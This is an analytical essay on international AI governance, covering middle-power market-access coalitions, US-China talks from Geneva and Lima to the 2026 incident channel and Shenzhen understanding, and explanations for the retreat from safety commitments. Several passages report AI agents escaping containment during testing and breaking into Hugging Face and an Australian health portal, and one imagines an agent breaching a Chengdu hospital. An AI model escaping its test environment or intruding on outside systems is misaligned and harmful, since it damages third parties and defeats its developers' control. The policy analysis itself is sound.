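These countries would first agree on common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. They would then open their markets only to developers that met these requirements, so a developer that refused would lose customers in all of those countries. Enforcement would require people able to judge the tests, so LaForge and Orr suggest that the countries pool resources for safety institutes, share testing facilities and set up a common system for monitoring and reporting incidents. Finally, the countries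 would bring a joint agenda to the Geneva summit in June 2027 and press for "red lines", limits that no frontier AI developer may cross.

The plan puts pressure on companies first and then on the governments in Washington and Beijing. It is meant to lead both governments to adopt stronger safeguards once their companies have to meet such requirements abroad. This is plausible, because a company that has already paid for an audit has less reason to oppose a law at home that requires one.

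Getting enough countries to join may be difficult. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call by the end of October, but India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories. Those governments would have to accept a much firmer commitment than the one they did not initially sign. At the November meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but also stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, which leaves little room for a single set of requirements.

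### Where the leverage is strong and weak

The main objection to all such plans is that the most important developers are outside the coalition's territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for halting the development of AI far beyond human abilities, describes US and Chinese participation as "key to any AI agreement". It makes the two countries the first members of its governing council, which other states with particular leverage might join later. Their participation does seem key if the aim is to stop the most advanced training worldwide, but a coalition with more limited aims could still achieve something without them.

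Middle powers have strong but limited leverage over companies such as OpenAI because they control access to their markets. If OpenAI wants to sell a new model to banks in Frankfurt, Toronto and Seoul, governments there can require an independent test before permitting the sale. The test would cost the company far less than losing those customers. American users would benefit too, since OpenAI would probably sell much the same model everywhere.

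A coalition's leverage as a buyer is much weaker before a sale. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped containment at OpenAI, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. This happened during the company's own testing, without a customer, so a rule about which models banks may buy would not have prevented it. A coalition could make access to its markets depend on how a company trains and tests its models, but it would then need evaluators inside laboratories in the United States, and the American government might not allow them in. Washington has more direct power over these companies. BetaKit reported in June that the American government had just halted the release of an Anthropic model.

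Restricting market access also gives the coalition less leverage over Chinese developers that publish open models, because there may be no sale for a government to forbid. The coalition could still bar its own banks and hospitals from using such a model, but criminals would ignore the ban.

Carrying out the threat might also hurt the members. If they shut out the best models, their companies could lose a useful product and perhaps some protection against cyberattacks, which the European Council on Foreign Relations gives as one reason to secure access. The United States could also retaliate. The institute says Washington has already used American technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. A coalition with good models of its own could make the threat more credibly, so building a capability club would strengthen the plan to use market access, but it would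 take years and a great deal of money.

Some critics think Europe should start with the powers it already has. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU to enforce its existing laws and the American government to use its anti-hacking laws to impose prison sentences or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Enforcing EU law is easier to arrange than a new coalition because the EU is already a large market with common rules. But it too works best against companies that do business in Europe.

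Supply chains are another source of pressure, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips. Middle powers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have companies that make chips or the machines that produce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the states controlling this supply could withhold the best chips from "compute havens", places that might otherwise attract developers trying to avoid safety rules. This could work well against a small country that welcomed such developers, because it would have few other places to buy the chips.

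Middle powers would find it far harder to use chips against the largest American developers. They would have to restrict sales to some of their own companies' best customers, and the developers could keep using the chips they already have. The paper's plan also assumes that the United States and its allies act together, and it proposes an American-led partnership to develop frontier AI. If Washington opposed the restrictions, its allies would control only part of the supply chain and would need American chips themselves.

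## The case for narrow agreements between Washington and Beijing

The governments of the United States and China have considerable direct influence over the laboratories that build the most capable models, while middle powers have little. The two governments have held occasional talks about AI since 2024. Supporters of these talks want them to agree on a few dangers that threaten both countries and keep competing on everything else. The results so far are small. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents and, by one American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

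### Why two countries might be enough

The United States and China host most of the world's supercomputing capacity, so an agreement between them would probably cover the country where a dangerous model is first developed. Neither country endorsed the A Coruña declaration on military AI, so it does little to restrain the two armed forces that matter most, even though it is worded far more carefully than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed on.

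A narrow agreement also avoids more of the disputes between the two governments. They disagree about chips, Taiwan, censorship and who should write technical standards. A general text on AI touches on most of these subjects, but some dangers have little to do with them. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) pointed out that the worst kind of AI catastrophe would devastate both countries, and that terrorists could use AI against either.

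Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and main American negotiator on AI, thinks the two countries can keep cooperation separate from rivalry. On 10 November 2026, he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences but still guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

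The case for narrow agreements is stronger for accidents than for military decisions. Neither country gains if one of its AI agents accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital, so both have a reason to keep a promise about accidents even when relations are bad. But an army that lets machines choose targets may act faster than its enemy, so each side would be tempted to break a promise to leave those choices to humans, especially if it suspected the other of breaking it first.

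### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, to discuss AI's risks. They issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second round. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology.

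In Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their own accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted the policy for itself in 2022, so the new development was China's agreement.

The Lima agreement is the best single piece of evidence for keeping agreements narrow. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Blueprint from the military AI summit in Seoul, which also called for human control over nuclear decisions. In Lima, it accepted much the same idea in one sentence, agreed with only the United States. China may have objected to some other part of the Blueprint, which covered much more, but that would still support narrow agreements, because a government can accept a sentence on its own that it would reject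 as part of a package.

The Lima sentence is clear because it concerns a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. Agreeing to it required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and neither gave the other any way to verify compliance. The sentence also doesn't cover the software that informs the person who decides. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, a president who orders a launch is still formally in control, but the result is just as bad as if a machine had made the decision.

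### The exchange before the September summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to communicate better about AI risks. In the first known exchange under this agreement, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg reported.

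China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, although their officials had met in Geneva more than two years before. The ministry may have been counting only talks with the Trump administration. Even so, the two governments seem to have started over instead of building on the Geneva meeting.

Trade officials were an unusual choice of negotiators for a safety matter. Xinhua's report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), placed the exchange within consultations on economic and trade issues. Officials who negotiate over tariffs meet often and have their presidents' attention, which helps get a subject onto a summit agenda. But they are not AI specialists, and they are used to trading concessions. If Beijing came to see the incident channel as something it could suspend in response to a new tariff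 or chip rule, the channel would lose most of its value, because it is meant to work when relations are bad.

Trump barely hinted at the proposal in public. On the morning of the summit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice.

### Two accounts of September

The White House said late on Friday 25 September that the United States and China had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in order "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and would hold the next exchange by November. They had separately agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House account.

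The Chinese account was similar in substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments said they would establish the incident channel and speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The military communications could matter as much as the incident channel, since a malfunctioning AI system near a warship would be first of all a military crisis.

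The U.S. and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but China's statement of 26 September referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, but Beijing did not adopt it. In November Trump said that Xi liked the term too, but Xinhua kept writing "AI".

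This quarrel over names is mostly trivial, but researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean AI far beyond human abilities. In that sense, a promise to report "SI incidents" might exclude nearly everything that has gone wrong so far. American officials plainly don't intend this, because they now use the term for AI in general. However, the two governments published no definition of the subject of their agreement, and their different names for it make a definition more necessary.

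The two governments also differed in emphasis. On 28 September China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). The American phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include that aim, but China could also use it to spend the meetings asking for better access to American technology, which Trump does not want to discuss.

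### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Their governments described the meeting's results on AI in several different ways, and the least official accounts were the most ambitious.

Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint four-point text that day, but it does not concern AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives it in full. The three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that dates from the Reagan years, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Each government published its own version, and these differ mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). The presidents did not repeat the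 Lima sentence on human control, though it would have fitted easily into the fourth point.

China also published its own account of Xi's conversation with Trump. In it, Xi told Trump that they needed to cooperate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in English in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The account is an official written record, but only of what Xi proposed. The longer summary in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* also presents the line as Xi's own and does not connect it with weapons or military decisions.

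Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He told Fox News about "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the White House on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails", saying super intelligence "may be too super". He didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). These statements may all describe one short exchange in which both leaders said that some safety rules would be sensible.

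Bessent was more specific, saying in a television interview on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. The American broadcaster VOA noted a few days later that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. The White House had not answered The Epoch Times' request for more information when the newspaper published *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

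Bessent's wording shows why a written text would help. In one interview he described the promise as covering "any" military decisions, then "major military actions", then the launch of a "major military operation". The difference matters for a ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile, when there is no time for a person to approve each shot. The first version would forbid this, and the other two probably would not. The versions also leave open what "involved" means. The word would cover even an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets and so decides very little.

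Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub made a similar point to VOA. He supported the understanding, but warned that commanders under wartime pressure may rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone first defines which decisions humans must make. He said China's armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than an enemy. The United States is moving in the same direction. Frudd reports that in September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

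The reported understanding on military decisions is based on one senior American official's account of a conversation between two presidents. The account may well be accurate, since it fits Xi's public statements and his 2024 agreement with Biden in Lima. If so, the understanding goes further than the Lima agreement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is less formal because both governments put the Lima commitment in writing.

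### How an incident warning would have to work

The incident channel is the most practical of the promises. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, and doctors there lose access to their records. Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in Virginia and have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the American government is behind it. A believable warning from Washington that the breach was an accident could stop China from retaliating. Such a case is plausible, since agents from American laboratories broke into outside systems more than once in 2026.

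The company would have to tell Washington about an incident before Washington could warn Beijing. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require the major AI companies to report serious incidents. A company has reasons to delay, such as lawsuits and anxious customers, and it may not know at first how far its agent has gone. The White House Accord would not solve this, because its chain of controls ends inside the company. China would need the same arrangement for its companies, including those that publish open models, though these developers may never learn what others do with a copy.

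The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. In the Chengdu case, Triolo's rule would produce a warning when the agent entered the network, and Chan's perhaps only when the records disappeared. The earlier warning is more useful, but Triolo's rule would produce many more warnings, and officials who receive one every week about a minor intrusion will soon stop reading them carefully.

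Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson also distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel suits accidents much better, because no government will announce an attack that it is carrying out itself. But a government might use the channel to warn about a criminal group, or to say that it is not behind an attack that appears to come from its territory.

Triolo expected that each side would also need technical staff to answer the other's messages, either in an existing AI safety body or in a new regulator. They would have to be on duty at all hours, speak a common language, and know enough to tell a serious incident from a false alarm. Sisson said that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, or something similarly critical, both countries' leaders should be told quickly. Neither government has named an office to do this work,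 and Bessent's Treasury is an unlikely place for one.

Protecting secrets is probably the hardest part. To be useful, the message to Beijing should describe how the agent works, which weakness it used to get in and how the hospital can recognise it, but these details would reveal something to China about an American company's most advanced model. American intelligence agencies may also have known about the weakness and wanted to keep it for their own use. The hospital's answer would show which Chinese systems are poorly defended. Triolo said the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could limit the first message to a few agreed facts, such as the time, the addresses involved and whether the agent is still running, and leave the rest for later.

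Finally, someone has to act on the warning. The American side should stop the agent if it can, and the Chinese side should hold back from retaliation while it checks the story. Trust matters here because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same message. Beijing would want evidence, such as the company's records of the test, and Washington would have to decide whether to reveal secrets in order to be believed.

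In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. The break-ins by American agents had shown that this was wrong. An official who believed Bessent's claim would be slow to accept an honest Chinese report of an accident.

The two governments have made very little of this design public. They have said that the channel will exist, and Bessent has said that it will be direct and carry alerts about serious incidents. When they announced it in September, it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Officials had still not settled the details on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Some of the silence may be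 sensible, since an attacker could learn from a published threshold how much damage he could do without setting off a warning. But domestic reporting rules cannot stay secret, because companies have to know them to obey them.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

In September the two sides had promised a further exchange by November. Bessent raised expectations for it in his speech on 10 November, saying that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them would have been new, because China is outside the AI safety institutes' network and its officials have therefore had few chances to compare such methods with American ones.

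It is uncertain whether any such session took place. Accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents and do not mention a separate meeting of officials on AI. The Korea Times had read the September promise as referring to the presidents' own meeting, in which case the two governments kept it. Officials may also have met quietly, but both governments had publicised their exchange in New York within days, so their silence in November suggests that no formal session took place.

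Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. They could publish terms for the incident channel there or put the military understanding in writing, but neither step has been reported as planned.

### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can accommodate. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much incentive to accept limits. A wider gap might make both countries more willing to slow down.

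McGuire said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them. He disagrees with the supporters of narrow agreements only about what a modest beginning is likely to lead to. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". He wanted each country to explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. That kind of cooperation needs no trust, since each government would be acting at home and for its own reasons.

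Some Chinese observers understand the bargain much as Bessent does. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, said that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological lead. He neither praised this arrangement nor called it unacceptable. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was much less favorable toward the nuclear talks that the three presidents had just promised, arguing that three-way negotiations would be "neither fair nor realistic" while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. If Beijing takes the same position, the nuclear dialogue may not become a place to discuss AI in nuclear command, although it would be a natural one.

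The record since 2024 fits McGuire's view a little better than the supporters'. In the two years since Lima, the governments have moved from one clear sentence about nuclear weapons to a broader but vaguer promise about military decisions and a channel whose terms they have not published. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, explained that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also declared how much AI matters to their competition, which makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together".

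The two promises differ greatly in how easily each side can check them. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target, so a broken promise on military decisions could go unnoticed for years. A broken promise to give warning is more likely to be discovered, because the victim sees the damage. If the hospital in Chengdu found an American agent in its network and Washington had said nothing, Beijing would know that the channel had failed, though not whether Washington had hidden the incident or had never heard of it. The incident channel is therefore the better place for the two governments to start.

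### Whether such deals replace wider cooperation

A channel between two governments does nothing for other governments. VOA recalled that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government portal for health data. The arrangement announced in September would not require Washington to tell Australia about such a breach. Australia might still expect to hear of it as an ally, but Kenya or Brazil would have less reason to.

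The Trump administration seems to prefer deals with Beijing to wider ones. Trump attacked global control of AI at the UN General Assembly in the week his administration proposed the incident channel, and again in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi. Months earlier, sources had told the South China Morning Post that the United States was emptying the G20 agenda and treating the Miami summit as a backdrop for a meeting with Xi (Patrick 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). The G20 would be a good place to extend a system of incident warnings to other large economies, including India, Brazil, Japan and the European Union, but it is less useful for that if the United States has cleared the agenda.

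The first point of the Shenzhen declaration may also trouble supporters of the UN. It commits China, Russia and the United States to reforming the UN so that it conforms to its "fundamental mission of international peace and security". American officials have used nearly the same words to argue that the UN should stay out of AI. Washington can therefore quote wording that Beijing has endorsed when it argues against the scientific panel, though China has presumably not changed its mind about the UN's role in AI, and the phrase is old and general enough to mean several things.

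China has otherwise kept up both its talks with the United States and its work in wider forums. It founded its organisation in Shanghai in July, talked to Bessent in September, and ratified the Shanghai agreement in November. In 2024, the United States co-sponsored China's UN resolution a few weeks after the Geneva talks. Talks between the two powers crowd out other forums mostly when one government wants them to.

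An agreement between two countries could also prepare for a wider one, and the incident channel is well suited to this. Amodei proposed this sequence to the Security Council, starting with small promises and ending with a global warning system. Once American and Chinese officials have agreed on what counts as a serious incident and what a first message should contain, other governments could adopt the same form without repeating the negotiation. The leaders who joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September had already asked for shared incident reports. They would need to see the form, so Washington and Beijing could publish a blank copy with the categories of incident and the facts to report, while keeping the warnings themselves secret.

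## Whether rivalry caused the retreat from safety commitments

Washington and Beijing resumed talks about AI risks in 2026, while relations between them were improving. This timing suggests that rivalry may have contributed to the earlier retreat, in which statements from the civilian summits stopped addressing dangerous models and the United States turned against most joint texts. But other factors could also explain the retreat. The United States had a new government, France and India had their own aims as hosts, companies had billions of dollars at stake, and officials had changed their minds about how dangerous AI was.

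### From DeepSeek to a truce

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American models at mathematics and programming. A week later Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies in February 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft were still adding to mistrust that September, when the two governments were discussing incident alerts.

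The trade war began on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit, when new American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. By April the United States was charging 145% on most Chinese goods and China was charging 125% on American ones. China also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, electric motors and weapons. The two governments cut their tariffs in May, but in October China extended the rare-earth controls and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

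Under the truce, the two governments suspended many of their measures without cancelling them. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from the German investor site aktiencheck.de, lists measures that could return when the truce runs out on 10 January 2027, including China's controls on rare earths, an extra 24% tariff on American goods, port fees for ships with American links and sanctions on American companies.

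### Chip controls

At first, American chip policy followed the trade dispute. In April 2025, when tariffs were at their highest, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier export controls. The administration reversed that decision in the summer, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to China under licence.

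Few sales followed. The Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* mentions reports from May 2026 that Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but the chips were still not reaching them in September, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In November Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council had expected in May that Chinese officials would accept worse chips for a while to protect themselves from American pressure later.

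On 16 November 2026, during the thaw, the administration tightened its controls with its rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Suppliers need a licence to provide these companies with more computing power than that of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading laboratories use tens of thousands of such chips to train one model. The rule can also apply to chips already in a data centre if the owner later starts renting them to a restricted company, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

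The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. Bessent's department was therefore drafting restrictions on Chinese AI companies while he prepared the dialogue with Beijing about AI risks.

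The Straits Times reported that China threatened countermeasures on 17 November but did not mention chips in its account of the Shenzhen meeting. On 30 November, China announced that exporters of advanced humanoid robots would need licences. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes this as retaliation for July's American restrictions on foreign robots, so the licence requirement may have had little to do with the chip rule.

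### Allies and Russia

The United States was also withdrawing from international bodies. Trump ordered it to leave the World Health Organization on his first day in office and UNESCO that July. In January 2026 he ordered it to leave 66 organisations, including the UN's climate science panel.

Relations with some friendly governments also suffered. Under the November rule, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Thailand, although Trump signed a trade agreement with Thailand that same week, as KJZZ reported. Late that month the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement with his Chinese counterpart supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN in it. The Netherlands is an American ally that helped start the summits on military AI, and China had endorsed neither of the last two summit texts. Elbalad (2026), an Egyptian news site citing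 the South China Morning Post, reported that Berendsen also opposed an American bill to tighten limits on exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

Russia's role is harder to connect to the retreat. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, before the first AI summit, so its conflict with the West spanned every summit and cannot easily explain why later texts differed from earlier ones. Russia endorsed the New Delhi declaration but not the Bletchley or Paris text. When Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the three agreed only to further talks on nuclear risks.

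### Relations and commitments by date

| Date | Relations between the powers | AI commitments and talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden tightens chip controls in December | US endorses both texts from the Seoul AI summit and the military Blueprint; China endorses none of them. The two hold talks in Geneva and agree on nuclear decisions in Lima |
| January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1 | |
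| February 2025 | US imposes new tariffs on China | Paris: China endorses; US and Britain refuse |
| April 2025 | Tariffs peak; China controls rare earths; US blocks H20 sales | |
| October to December 2025 | Busan truce; Trump allows H200 sales | |
| January 2026 | Trump orders withdrawal from 66 international organisations | |
| February 2026 | Truce holds | A Coruña: neither power endorses. New Delhi: both endorse |
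| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | The two agree to communicate better about AI risks |
| July 2026 | US restricts some foreign robots | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; 29 countries sign China's agreement in Shanghai |
| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington; the two extend the truce | US and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | New US chip rule; Shenzhen meeting; Chinese robot controls | Trump announces "joint guardrails"; Bessent reports an understanding on military decisions |

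### What rivalry would predict

If rivalry caused the retreat, governments should have promised less on safety when relations worsened and more when they improved. States should also have divided roughly into America's allies and China's partners.

The Paris summit came just after DeepSeek's release and the first new tariffs, so it fits the first prediction, but it fits the second badly. China endorsed the statement alongside France, Germany and Japan, while Britain refused. Fear of China is very unlikely to have decided who signed, since most of America's allies endorsed the same statement as China. Rivalry could explain Britain's refusal if Britain was staying close to the United States, but the British government denied that.

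The order of events is also evidence against rivalry as the cause. France chose the name "AI Action Summit" and the summit's main themes in 2024, before Trump's re-election and DeepSeek's release of R1. R1's release in January 2025 may have hardened the American position, but it came too late to explain why France had moved away from safety.

Rivalry explains the retreat no better during the thaw between the United States and China. By February 2026 the truce had held for more than three months, yet governments meeting in New Delhi removed nearly all the remaining safety language, neither power joined the A Coruña declaration, and the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel. In Shenzhen that November, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Better relations led to talks between the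 two governments, but the United States did not return to global governance.

The trade dispute may have eased without the wider rivalry weakening. Zhu Feng, who directs an institute of international studies at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that "strategic competition between China and the US cannot be easily changed", and the November chip rule supports him. But if the rivalry was about as strong in calm months as in tense ones, it cannot by itself explain why governments promised more at some times than at others. It was already strong in 2023, when Biden was restricting chip sales and the US and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

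There is better evidence that rivalry affected particular American decisions. In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reported. Although he stated this motive directly, competition with China is a persuasive public argument for any politician who already dislikes regulation, so preserving the lead may not have been his only reason.

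### A new government hostile to regulation

If this explanation is right, American policy would have changed in January 2025 regardless of China, and other countries would not necessarily have followed. Consistent with this, the United States endorsed demanding texts in Seoul in 2024 and then refused a mild one in Paris. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. The Republican Party had promised the repeal the previous July, so at least that decision was not a response to DeepSeek's success.

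Given its withdrawals from UNESCO and the climate panel, the United States would probably have been suspicious of a UN body on AI even if China had no AI industry. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American endorsement in New Delhi may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. Those positions would explain Washington's choices in both Paris and New Delhi, regardless of its relations with Beijing.

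The change of government in Washington does not completely rule out rivalry as a cause. In his order on leaving the World Health Organization, Trump complained that China paid far less to it than the United States did. More importantly, the change of government cannot explain why China declined to endorse the Seoul texts in 2024, or why France wrote so little about dangerous models. Nor does it explain why the administration changed course in 2026, when it asked companies to let the government review new models, signed the White House Accord with six of them, and proposed incident warnings to China.

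### Hosts who wanted growth and access

If the hosts' aims mattered most, the summit texts should have varied even when relations between the powers stayed the same. Two summits in February 2026 fit this explanation well. Spain's produced a detailed text on the risks of military AI, and two weeks later India's produced a general one about sharing AI's benefits.

France and India both had their own reasons to shift the focus away from safety. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. India admitted 300,000 people to its summit, which Brookings called "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Brookings attributes the shift from safety towards wider use to many countries wanting AI and fearing that cost, regulation or unsuitable systems would exclude them. On this account, the shift would have happened even if the United States and China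 had been on good terms.

This is the best explanation of what the civilian texts contained, but it cannot explain which governments endorsed them. Hosts also take other governments' views into account when they write. India left out several words that American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris, so it may have written the text partly to win American support. If hosts also dropped subjects because they expected the great powers to quarrel over them, rivalry could have shaped the text before any diplomat objected to it.

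### Commercial pressure

If companies drove the retreat, we would expect governments to have weakened the promises most likely to cost those companies money, and to have been willing to trade with a rival where the profits were large.

Chip sales fit this explanation best. KJZZ reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. Rivalry alone does not easily explain why Trump allowed H200 sales. But one argument for selling, that China will otherwise build its own chips sooner, is strategic as well as commercial.

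The evidence on safety promises is much thinner. Sixteen companies made detailed commitments in Seoul, and two years later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules. They may have wanted rules that suited their own businesses, but the industry was hardly united against safety. Companies presumably made governments wary of binding duties, but they had the same interest in 2023, when the Bletchley text named risks without creating any such duties. Their influence therefore does not explain why governments at later summits stopped mentioning those risks.

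Some domestic pressure in 2026 favoured caution. KJZZ reported that voters from both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data-centre growth, and that outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. He announced the "joint guardrails" soon afterwards.

### Changed views of the danger

Governments might also have written less about safety because officials had come to think AI was less dangerous. If so, several governments should have started writing more about safety again at about the same time, after something frightening happened.

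The evidence that governments retreated because they had come to see AI as less dangerous is weak. Scientists had not shown by early 2025 that frontier models were safer than people had feared, and the first International AI Safety Report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. American officials did speak differently about the risks after January 2025, but mostly because different people held the jobs, so it is hard to separate a change of opinion from a change of government.

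The recovery in 2026 fits much better. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), Mythos had found nearly 300 flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20. By early May the administration was considering whether the government should review new models before release. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) called Mythos "apparently a gamechanger". It also cited Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought China was taking the risks more seriously after one of its technical committees published a realistic account of weaknesses in Chinese models.

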